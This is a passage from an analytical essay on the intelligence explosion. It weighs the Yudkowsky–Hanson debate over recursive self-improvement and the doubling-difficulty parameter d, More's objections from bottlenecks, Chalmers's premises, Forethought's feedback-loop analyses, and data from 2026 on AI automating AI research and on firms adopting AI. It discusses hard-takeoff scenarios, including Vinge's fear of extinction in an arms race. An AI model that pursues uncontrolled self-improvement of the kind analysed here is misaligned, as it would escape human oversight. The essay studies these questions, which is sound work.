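If *d* is less than 2, the durations add up to 4/(2 − *d*) years. The first row is Yudkowsky's scenario, and the last is the possibility that Hanson raised in 1996. After about sixteen years, researchers would think 16 times as fast as at the start if *d* = 3, and 256 times as fast if *d* = 2. Yudkowsky and Hanson could therefore accept the same model and disagree only about the value of *d*.

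Kurzweil once in effect defended the row for *d* = 2. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalled asking him why his chart of Moore's law continued unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer has a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil answered that Moore's law would continue because of superintelligence. He seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as minds became better at improving them. Yudkowsky could not see why the two rates should match. The match would have to be close, because *d* = 1.9 gives an infinite speed after 40 years, and any value above 2 gives growth that slows down. But it would take a long time to tell such cases apart, since the first five doublings take nine years with *d* = 1.9 and eleven with *d* = 2.1.

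### Hanson's case that the easy gains run out

In his comment of 1998, Hanson imagined an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. If intelligence shortens every mental task, and this task stays equally hard, the engineer's intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. But a sensible engineer makes the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Hanson gave several examples of growth that ought to have exploded on Yudkowsky's reasoning and had not:

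- Students learn more, and they also learn how to learn. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, though, so the benefit of extra schooling eventually falls off.
- Factory workers become more productive with practice, but their improvement typically slows over time.
- Average IQ scores rose a great deal in the twentieth century, as the world found better ways to think and teach. They rose steadily, without accelerating.
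- Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' design tasks had become harder as well.

The examples of students, factory workers and IQ scores are weaker than they look, because they all involve people who cannot rebuild their brains. A student who learns how to learn still has the same neurons, running at the same speed. The example of chip engineers is closer to Yudkowsky's scenario, and he and Hanson argued about that example on the list that September.

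Hanson called the passage from "Staring into the Singularity" the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. In a post that Finney and colleagues preserve, he tested it against history. If the speed of chip improvement depends on total human and computer thinking, it should have risen with population. But population grew enormously for a long time while computing hardware did not improve at all, and its tripling since 1930 had not shortened hardware's doubling time to match. If the speed depends only on the thinking devoted to chip research, it should have risen with the number of chip researchers. Hanson believed that it hadn't, and he doubted that hiring twice as many researchers next year would halve the doubling time. He asked whether anyone had figures.

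The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues later calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip had come to take about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Their data covered a little over four decades, or about 21 doublings at one every two years. The number of researchers needed therefore rose by about 15% per doubling, which makes *d* about 1.15.

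Hanson was therefore right that chips become harder to improve, but on these figures the difficulty grows far too slowly to prevent an explosion. If *d* had been 2, the industry would have needed to double its research staff with every doubling of density, ending up with about two million times as many people. Yudkowsky's paper quotes the researcher Carl Shulman making a similar point, that Intel does not employ 343 million people.

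### Computers that already helped

The calculation counts only human researchers, and Damien Sullivan had explained in 1998 why this could mislead. Yudkowsky had described progress so far as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Sullivan objected that engineers used programs to lay out and simulate chips before building them, and used each generation of chips to design a faster one. He doubted that they could have designed the 1998 chips in two years without the previous generation, and thought they might not have managed it at all.

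Yudkowsky's loop, or something like it, had therefore been running for decades and had produced ordinary exponential growth. Sullivan expected that computers would next come up with the ideas too, but he saw no reason why this would make growth explosive. If the engineers' computers count as part of the research effort, that effort has risen far more than eighteenfold, and *d* might be close to 2 after all.

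Better computers speed up engineers' work only to the extent that their old computers were holding them back. In the 2008 essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky argued that computers were not what held Intel's engineers back. If the engineers suddenly had computers of the quality expected for 2018, he expected a Moore's law doubling to take perhaps 17 months instead of 18. A naive believer in the feedback loop between computers and chip design might predict a doubling every 1.8 months, ten times as fast as before.

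He and Sullivan can both be right, because engineers may be unable to work without computers and yet gain little from faster ones. Human thought was the slow part of chip design, and Yudkowsky's scenario differs from the past because it speeds up that part. This makes the low estimate of *d* more credible, but it also shows that past data can establish little without a separate estimate of what the machines contributed.

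### Yudkowsky's defence

When Hanson criticised the scenario in 1998, Yudkowsky replied the same day that it illustrated positive feedback and did not describe a plausible situation. He saw no justification for extrapolating the doubling time forever, or for assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. The scenario also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in intelligence beyond speed, which he expected to produce several sharp spikes of progress.

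He called it a "least-case argument", meaning that it showed how much would follow from speed alone. He argued that if his critics accepted that the world might look unknowable to present humans in a million or a billion years, they were disputing only the speed of change. They based their idea of a comfortable speed on the curve of human progress, but he argued that progress would no longer follow that curve once technology could improve the minds that create technology.

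This scenario is a lower bound only if everything it omits would speed up progress. Nanotechnology might, but rising difficulty would slow progress, as would any research that has to wait for physical processes. The scenario is therefore a simplification, and actual progress could be faster or slower.

Yudkowsky thought AI could avoid these delays better than people could. That September, he wrote that human enhancement was a slow cycle with two stages, because people first have to develop a technology and then use it to become smarter. He said the surgical methods needed years of lead time and had to begin in infancy to be truly effective. An AI that rewrites its own code needs only one stage. He called a program that could start this process a *seed AI*, and believed it could be far less capable than a human at first.

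Yudkowsky thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and an effort like the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman AI running within five years. The singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. He had no measurement of *d* to support this. But a week earlier, in a post on what he and Hanson could usefully debate, he had told Hanson that arguments from analogy were "basically unresolvable". He wanted to argue instead about the dynamics of a specific AI design, and in 1998 nobody had a design that worked.

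### A faster mind and a better one

In his 1998 comment on the singularity, Max More did not doubt that human-level AI would arrive. His first doubt was whether it would lead quickly and almost automatically to superintelligence.

More accepted that what Vinge called weak superhumanity would be easy, since an AI with human abilities would think faster on a faster computer. But Vinge had observed that a dog that thinks very fast still can't play chess. Strong superhumanity requires a better kind of mind, and More saw no reason to expect speed to produce one. He argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have a limited imagination, have trouble following long chains of reasoning, need the cooperation of slower minds, and have to wait for the results of its experiments. Chislenko made a similar point in his comment. He wrote that if people can model a small insect now and have computers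 a million times as powerful in forty years, they will only get a lot of very fast insects.

More then asked why human-level AI should be able to create smarter-than-human intelligence when the world's many human cognitive scientists had not. One AI might think faster than one person, but people can divide a problem among a whole community. He concluded that faster thinking would not make much difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. He granted that a superintelligence would find it easier to build the next one, but thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

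Yudkowsky's 2013 paper answers the point about communities well. Ten people working for ten years achieve more than a hundred people working for one, because many steps in a problem depend on earlier ones. Similarly, a fast processor can imitate several slow ones by switching between their tasks, but several slow ones cannot always match a fast one. He believed that better-designed minds would matter most, larger or faster minds less, and greater numbers of minds least. He pointed out that no number of chimpanzees can match a human's intellectual output.

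Yudkowsky used an extreme case to argue for the value of speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics should allow thought to run at least a million times as fast. A mind at that speed could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would experience the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of the computing pioneer Alan Turing in less than 21 hours. He asked whether anyone still believed that such minds would take eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips.

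According to More, the need for experiments would limit how much faster superintelligent minds could make progress. For example, if a factory takes one month to make a test chip, a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a human would still have to wait that month, which it would experience as more than 80,000 years.

To include such delays in the model, let *d* = 1, as in Yudkowsky's version, but suppose that six months of every doubling go to manufacturing and testing that faster thinking cannot shorten. The first doubling still takes two years, including eighteen months of thinking. The next ones take 1.25, 0.88 and 0.69 years, and the durations approach half a year. Hyperbolic growth thus becomes exponential, with a doubling time of six months. That would be extraordinarily fast, but it would never reach infinity, and people would have years to notice it. A self-improving AI would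 avoid the delay only while it could improve its software without new chips.

More's distinction between speed and quality is too sharp. The philosopher David Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved over five years. It might have no thought that a human couldn't have, given enough time, but that would matter little to anyone who had to compete with it.

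### Chalmers and the size of each step

In a 2010 article, Chalmers put the argument into a form that academic philosophers could examine. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries on the article and restated his premises. In these premises, AI means human-level artificial intelligence, AI+ means anything above that level, and AI++ means intelligence as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse.

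1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each of Chalmers's claims holds only if nothing intervenes, such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision by the machines not to build successors. He uses "before long" to mean roughly within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. A reader can therefore reject Yudkowsky's four years, or even More's surge of progress over decades, and still accept Chalmers's conclusion.

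The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that, within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that each increase might be much smaller than the one before, in which case intelligence would approach a limit, as in the series that starts 100, 150, 175. Chalmers replied that his definitions rule this out by requiring every step to have a certain minimum size. He acknowledged that this settles only the formal point, because the premise might be false under those definitions, and he had no decisive argument for it. He thought the whole case might depend on the proportionality thesis, and found it mildly disappointing that none of the commentators had concentrated on it.

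His thesis is about the size of each gain in intelligence, and *d* is about the work needed for each doubling of speed. An explosion on Yudkowsky's timetable needs both to be favourable. Chalmers's slower conclusion doesn't need a low *d*, because even with *d* = 3, the researchers in the model would think a thousand times as fast after about 230 years.

Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually lead to AI++ even without machines. Chalmers replied that IQ scores were rising by about three points per decade, so three centuries would add 90 points, enough to reach AI+ at most.

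Chalmers also passed on an argument from a teacher who had heard him speak at Berkeley. The teacher defined a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects a teaching explosion, so the parody shows that Good's reasoning isn't valid merely because of its form. Chalmers suggested that the capacity of pupils' brains may cause diminishing returns, a limit that need not apply to designers of machines. Good's argument needs a fact about machines that does not hold for teachers, which he never supplied.

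### Looking for the rate of return

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to state what that fact would be. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons released by the fissions that one neutron causes. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down after 28 minutes. A small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If *k* had reached the same value without them, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

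For an AI, the corresponding number is how much further improvement each improvement pays for. Yudkowsky described what would happen at different values:

- With *k* below 1, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so reinvestment soon achieves almost nothing.
- With *k* slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". AIs gradually take over more of the world's intellectual work, and economic growth speeds up with them. He attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
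- With *k* well above 1, there is an explosion, as an AI rewrites its software or acquires far more hardware within a short time.

Yudkowsky collected evidence that points in different directions. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, which suggests that growth in intelligence would slow. But their algorithms also improved greatly. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 on hardware that performed 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion. Human evolution also hints that progress need not slow, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He concluded that no single law covers all these cases and that each is evidence about a different kind of investment.

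He and Hanson disagreed about how to use such evidence. Hanson preferred an *outside view*, which predicts an event from the record of similar events rather than from its inner details, because people who reason from details tend to be overconfident. He warned that it is far too easy to invent new theories, and that people should first test them on matters they know well. His own record of past jumps in the economy's growth rate pointed to another one.

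Yudkowsky relied on an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, economists found that an apparently stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted once the authorities tried to exploit it. Lucas concluded that a pattern holds only while its causes stay the same. Human brains are one of the causes of Moore's law, so Yudkowsky expected the pattern to change when other minds took over the work. He also complained that each person who took the outside view chose a different set of similar events and got a different answer.

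I think neither method could have settled the matter in 2013.

Yudkowsky conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions. Hanson's figures depended on the assumption that a change in the researchers themselves would resemble the arrival of farming or industry.

### Thorstad and Forethought

The philosopher David Thorstad disputed the growth assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). An explosion requires intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the human level many times over. Thorstad considered this an extraordinary claim that needed strong evidence, which he did not find in Chalmers or Bostrom. He argued that good ideas become harder to find, that a single slow stage can hold up a whole process, that physical resources run out, and that improvements in hardware tend to bring much smaller improvements in performance.

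His argument about bottlenecks is stronger than his argument about ideas. Ideas can become harder to find without preventing an explosion as long as *d* stays below 2, and it is well below 2 according to the figures for chips. A bottleneck, however, can turn an explosion into steady growth whatever the value of *d*.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, distinguished feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production, and examined the bottlenecks in each. An AI that improves AI software can run the improved software on existing chips, so this loop could be the fastest. Better chip designs have no effect until factories make the chips, and increasing production requires building more factories, which takes time.

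Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also from 2025, studied only the software loop. It assumed that ordinary software improvements would feed back into further research, without any sudden jump in ability. The result depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1.

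This is the old dispute about *d* in another form. If each doubling takes *d* times as much work as the last, then after the first few doublings, the total work also grows by a factor of about *d* each time. So *r* is 1/log₂ *d*, which is above 1 exactly when *d* is between 1 and 2. For the chip figures, *d* is 1.15 and *r* is about 5.

Forethought concluded from the history of AI algorithms that the software loop could overcome diminishing returns. It considered two bottlenecks, the months it takes to train a new model and the computing power that experiments use, and found possible ways around both. The conclusion is plausible but far from certain. Researchers made past gains in software while their supply of chips was growing rapidly, and larger experiments probably helped them. If so, an estimate that credits all the progress to researchers overstates how much to expect from an explosion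 in their number without a similar increase in chips.

### AI research by AI in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing part of the research that produces AI systems, so companies could begin to measure how much they contributed. Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. According to a broader index in Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact level may be inaccurate.

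Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in research. This is unsurprising, because if AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74% as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do at least half the work instantly. The comparison is rough because the index counts shares of work, not of time, but it shows that AI can automate a large share of the work while speeding up research only modestly. The gain could rise steeply later, since the same calculation gives a tenfold speed-up at 90%.

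OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

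An independent test found a similar gap between doing the work and judging it. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but they fit More's suspicion that a system can work quickly at a human level without having the better ideas that further progress requires.

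Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for an explosion. A paper published the same month by more than twenty researchers included tentative extrapolations, some of which suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026). Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario began at roughly that point, with computers doing the research instead of humans. The extrapolations concern how long a project AI can complete and do not estimate how much harder each improvement would make the next.

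## The speed of change in the wider world

A mind could become far more capable while the world around it stayed much the same. Suppose an AI redesigns itself overnight and by morning understands cancer better than any doctor. Hospitals will still stock the same drugs. Someone has to manufacture new ones, test them on patients for months or years, and persuade doctors to prescribe them. So even if an intelligence explosion happens, daily life could still take decades to change.

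The terms *hard takeoff* and *soft takeoff* tend to hide the difference between how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and how quickly the rest of the world changes, because people who expect the first to happen quickly usually expect the same of the second. Later writers also distinguished a takeoff's speed from its smoothness. As AISafety.info explains, a takeoff can become very fast without any sudden jump. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, predicts a "slow takeoff" of this kind that ends in hyperbolic growth.

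### A month or two, or an hour

In 1993 Vinge wrote that the singularity would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution. He imagined researchers adjusting a few parameters of a model whose predecessors had all been "catatonic", and being surprised by the result. He then asked rhetorically what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after that. He did not calculate these well-known figures. He answered that he could offer only analogies, such as the rise of humankind, and that the posthuman era would have begun.

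Five years later, in a post that Finney and colleagues preserve, Vinge ranked the possibilities as bets. He put a very hard takeoff first and no singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage very complex software. Two slower routes, intelligence amplification and "Metaman" (the gradual merging of people and machines into a global organism), tied for third. Vinge told More that he hoped for a soft takeoff, which would be much safer. He thought a hard takeoff during an arms race might cause a real extinction, as two states spied on each other and took ever bigger risks in the final hours.

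Yudkowsky's estimate of one hour to one year depended partly on *molecular nanotechnology*, the construction of objects by machines that put individual molecules in place. Drexler had proposed such a machine, the general assembler, which could make almost anything, including copies of itself. Nobody has built one. Production would be fast because the assemblers could copy themselves. If one kilogram of assemblers doubled every day and never ran short of materials or energy, it would grow to about a million tonnes after thirty days.

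In his post of 18 September, preserved by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky wrote that he had only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology, but that Drexler had assured him fast infrastructures were possible. If Drexler ever doubted that people could program such fast computers, Yudkowsky would assure him in turn that this seemed more probable than nanotechnology. His estimate required both men to be right, and he could judge only the claim about programming. He knew of nobody who understood every field well enough to project the whole course of events.

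Vinge relied less on nanotechnology. He praised Drexler's "spectacular insights" into how far technology might go, but he expected rapid change mainly because of faster simulation. This is a reason to expect fast thinking, but it doesn't establish how long anything would take to build.

Even Yudkowsky allowed for a slow stage. In his comment for Hanson, he described a "Horizon" that could last a generation, during which the first enhanced minds complicate history, wealth grows and societies come under strain. The "Transcend" that follows, when an AI rewrites itself, could take a fraction of a second. He hoped someone would build a self-improving AI early enough to avoid the dangers of the Horizon.

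### Superintelligence with and without nanotechnology

In his comment for Hanson, Bostrom considered what superintelligence and nanotechnology would each do without the other. He expected nanotechnology alone to bring progress that was very fast by 1998 standards, but no singularity. Engineers would still face huge design problems with every complex machine or medical instrument, and several years would pass before nanotechnology produced most goods. Vinge agreed, and expected the tools and design problems to become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

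Bostrom ruled out the most extreme possibilities from superintelligence alone, such as the conversion of the Earth into a giant computer within days. He still thought that important features of the world could change radically in a very short time, especially if those features include thoughts and experiences. Including them makes a large difference, because a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would live through more than four centuries in an afternoon. Someone who cares about the total amount of experience would say that the world had changed enormously, even though people nearby might have noticed very little.

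Bostrom expected nanotechnology and AI to arrive close together, whichever came first. He thought nanotechnology would make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain, and guessed that neural networks or genetic algorithms might then produce AI within a few years. If those methods failed, people could upload outstanding human minds and run them faster. He also thought a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly.

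A hard takeoff in the physical world depends heavily on that last step, and Bostrom gave little argument for it. A superintelligence would have to make the first assembler with existing equipment, which would not work any faster under the direction of a cleverer mind. Sandberg warned in his comment that people who can make powerful tiny devices may not know how to use them efficiently, and that even advanced factories need time to retool and test.

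### More's surge

More was sceptical of the leap from human-level AI to superintelligence. He found it even less plausible that everything would change "within hours or days or, at most, a few weeks" once a superhuman mind existed. He argued that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to alter the world. It would mostly have to work at the pace of large organisations, which are slow but dominant. Physical changes would also take time, unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics already existed when it arrived.

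More thought that the pace would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. A few of them would hardly speed up a world economy of billions of people. Superintelligence could spread more quickly if it came from joining humans to machines, which he considered the most likely route. As evidence, he pointed to office computers, which businesses had used for decades, though productivity had only recently begun to improve as companies reorganised their work around them. He therefore expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with progress faster than anyone is used to but never close to a vertical curve.

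The office computer shows how organisations run by people respond to a new tool, but it is a weaker guide to organisations that machines could run by themselves. Benford argued that whoever passed through the singularity would still have to deal with the rest of humanity to command physical power, while Vinge found it plausible that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. Vinge also expected new technologies to be so superior, and so easy to install, that even owners with enormous investments in old equipment would have to adopt them. If he is right, slow organisations would not hold back change in the wider world.

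### Social shear

In a 7 September post preserved by Finney and colleagues, Finney suggested that economic growth might be the wrong measure of progress after the arrival of powerful machines. Laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, because people are conservative and have invested heavily in existing technology. He called the result "social shear", after the strain in a material whose layers slide past one another. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, others would hang back, and others would try to hold society together.

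Hanson replied that growth had been like this for a long time. He said people had always had many more ideas than they could carry out, and that the rate at which they could absorb changes had long limited growth.

If progress is limited by how fast society can absorb new ideas, more ideas alone do little good. A hospital that can introduce ten new procedures a year benefits from having a thousand to choose from, but it still introduces only ten. This limit can rise. Sandberg observed that recent technologies had spread faster than earlier ones. In the 1980s, when few people except the rich owned a mobile phone, Swedes nicknamed it the "yuppie's teddy bear", and by 1998 a sizeable share of the population had one. Machines could raise the limit much further if they also put ideas into practice.

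### Hanson's model of machine labour

Hanson soon calculated what would happen in that case. On 30 September, ten days after Porter's coin toss, Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, told the list that he had finally done some formal analysis. The paper itself, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard formula for the output of an economy:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

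Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. With α at 0.25, 1% more labour adds about 0.25% to output.

At first only people supply labour. Once computers are cheap enough, investors also buy machines that can replace people, and L becomes the sum of human and machine workers. Hanson assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology by 1%, while the price of computers halves every two years, a continuous rate of about 34.7% a year. Steady growth before the change is then

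(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3% a year,

and after it

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45% a year.

One early prediction is that the economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years, for two reasons. First, labour would grow as fast as falling computer prices allow, rather than only as fast as the human population. This would make the numerator in the formula for the growth rate five times as large. Second, the economy could use its output to make more workers, as it already does to build more factories and computers, and these workers would add to output in turn. This feedback would shrink the denominator by about half.

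Hanson tried other values. With all three exponents 20% higher, and technology growing more slowly to keep the starting rate the same, the new doubling time fell below six months. If customers insisted on human service for some jobs, so that human labour kept an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time rose to 27 months. When he also let technology improve with experience, lowering the human exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth was no longer steady but accelerated endlessly. A result that changes so much with the third decimal place isn't much use as a forecast, and Hanson used fixed rates of improvement for his main estimates.

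Growth of 45% a year would be extraordinary, but much slower than Vinge's timescale of a month or two. The economy would be about 8% larger after two months and would take fifteen years to grow a thousandfold. Hanson's model also leaves out More's delays, because new capital is ready for use immediately and never wears out. But technology in the model improves no faster when machines do the research, so the true growth rate could be higher or lower than Hanson's estimate.

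The fast part of an economy would not necessarily have to wait for the slow part. If machine-run firms began with a thousandth of the world's current output and doubled their output every 18 months, they would match today's world economy after fifteen years. They would need enough land, materials and energy to keep growing, and they might have to buy these from people who were slow to sell.

### Weak links

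In Hanson's formula, enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another, but More's bottlenecks imply that it often can't. Aghion, Jones and Jones suggested in 2017 that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes two newer treatments of this idea. Charles Jones (2026) found that if automated and human tasks depend on one another, even fully automating some tasks produces only a limited gain. Pascual Restrepo (2025) extended the argument to an economy with human-level AI by separating bottleneck work from accessory work.

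Demirer and his colleagues model software production as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with new human effort. The central number is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Hanson's formula has an elasticity of 1, while Demirer and his colleagues estimated it at 0.25 for AI output and the human work that follows.

To see the effect of this difference, suppose that a product needs both machine work and human work, which count equally at the start, and that the amount of human work never changes.

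| Increase in machine work | Output with elasticity 1 | Output with elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.41 times | 1.21 times |
| 10 times | 3.16 times | 1.26 times |
| 1,000 times | 31.6 times | 1.26 times |

With an elasticity of 1, output is the square root of machine work and can grow without limit. With an elasticity of 0.25, increasing machine productivity from ten times to a thousand times its starting level adds almost nothing to output.

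Hanson reached 45% growth by assuming that machines can replace people completely, so production never has to wait for human work. Economists who expect bottlenecks could accept that result for a fully automated economy, but they would object to his 27-month case, in which people still do a few jobs. If those jobs were essential and nothing could replace them, they would eventually keep growth close to the pace of human work.

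### Faster coding and slower firms

Software is a good place to look for these bottlenecks because programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI privately.

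Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (bundles of related changes). But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, packaged versions that people can install.

The gains shrank again once the software reached the public. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The new apps may be worse, or people may need time to discover them, but the data cannot show which. Demirer and his colleagues also cite a study which found that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025 while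 their average quality fell.

The exact figures are uncertain. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, although the two groups had shown similar trends beforehand. The data exclude most software that companies write for their own use. Lines of code are also a poor measure of progress, because a program can be longer than it needs to be, and a count of releases misses any increase in what each release contains. Even so, the gap between 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases is what More would have predicted.

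Firms have taken up AI more slowly than programmers have. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about their AI use every two weeks. According to Fortune (2024), the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. The question changed in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), so the older and newer figures are not directly comparable. On the new question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows a rise from 17.3% that month to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026.

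That is about seven percentage points in under eleven months. At that rate, the remaining firms would need another nine years. Recent estimates suggest that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, which would mean about sixfold growth over the same eleven months.

Estimates of AI adoption vary widely with firm size, who is surveyed and what counts as use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Census data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) put adoption at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, but 32% when weighted by employment, which gives large firms more weight. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reported that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025. The St. Louis Fed's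 *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts business adoption much higher, with more than half of businesses paying for an AI product by September 2026.

These percentages count a firm that drafts one email with AI the same as one that has rebuilt a department around it, so they don't measure how much a firm has changed. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All of the owners had attended the bank's training programme, so they are hardly typical, but the gap between use and integration resembles the one More saw with office computers.

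More's surge therefore fits the years before superintelligence well. But the same evidence is a poor test of his disagreement with Vinge, because people do most of the slow steps, such as reviewing code, approving a release and reorganising a company, and a superintelligence might take over all of them. Software also costs almost nothing to copy, so a study of software cannot show how long it takes to build a factory, let alone the first assembler.

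Human customers could still limit the pace of change even after machines did all the work, because people have only so many hours to spend on apps. This would slow an economy that serves people, but not machines that were building more machines.

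## Minds that humans could not understand

A superintelligence that took over the slow steps in laboratories and firms would be making decisions that people make there now. Vinge doubted that people could understand how it made them, and Porter's coin toss came out on his side. The claim has three versions of very different strength:

- A thought is *closed* to humans if nobody could ever grasp it, even with unlimited time and paper.
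- A thought is *out of reach* if people could grasp it, but only with more time or memory than they will ever have.
- A thought is *alien* if people could grasp it but could not imagine having it.

Ordinary computers already do work that a person with a pencil could not practically do. A chip performs a billion additions in a fraction of a second, which would take a person 32 years at one addition per second. In 1974, the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the standard example of an alien mind, the bat. Zoologists can explain how a bat finds a moth by echoes, but they cannot imagine what perceiving the world that way is like for the bat.

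Bostrom made a similar point in his comment for Hanson. Someone might correctly predict that a future civilisation will fill the universe with pleasure and still have no idea what such intense pleasure would feel like. In this sense, he wrote, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish.

Nobody can give an example of a closed thought, because anyone who could state one would already partly understand it. Arguments that closed thoughts exist therefore have to be indirect, and in the 1990s they usually started with animals.

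### The goldfish argument

Vinge wrote in 1993 that humanity was entering a regime as different from its past "as we humans are from the lower animals". Hanson's comment quoted him as comparing people with goldfish, who are "permanently clueless" about the human world. The argument behind the comparison runs as follows:

1. Posthumans would stand to humans as humans stand to goldfish.
2. Goldfish cannot understand humans.
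3. Understanding fails in proportion to the gap in intelligence between two minds.
4. Humans could therefore not understand posthumans.

If the argument is sound, people could not understand posthuman thoughts however long they had, just as a goldfish could not understand human thoughts even with a thousand years to think about them.

In a post of 19 September 1998 preserved by Finney and colleagues, Vinge expected a change on the scale of the difference between a human and "a chimpanzee (or a goldfish :-)". The two animals imply very different limits on what humans could understand. A chimpanzee that lives with people can learn to beg from them, deceive them and open their locks, so it understands a fair amount about them.

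Eugene Leitl, another member of the Extropians list, defended the larger gap in July 1998. Insects perceive and represent vastly more than viroids, which are small infectious pieces of genetic material. Leitl found it presumptuous to assume that nothing could be similarly far above the "bipedal ape". His comparison is a good reason to think that much greater minds are possible, but it doesn't show that people would fail to understand them, because neither viroids nor insects try to understand anything.

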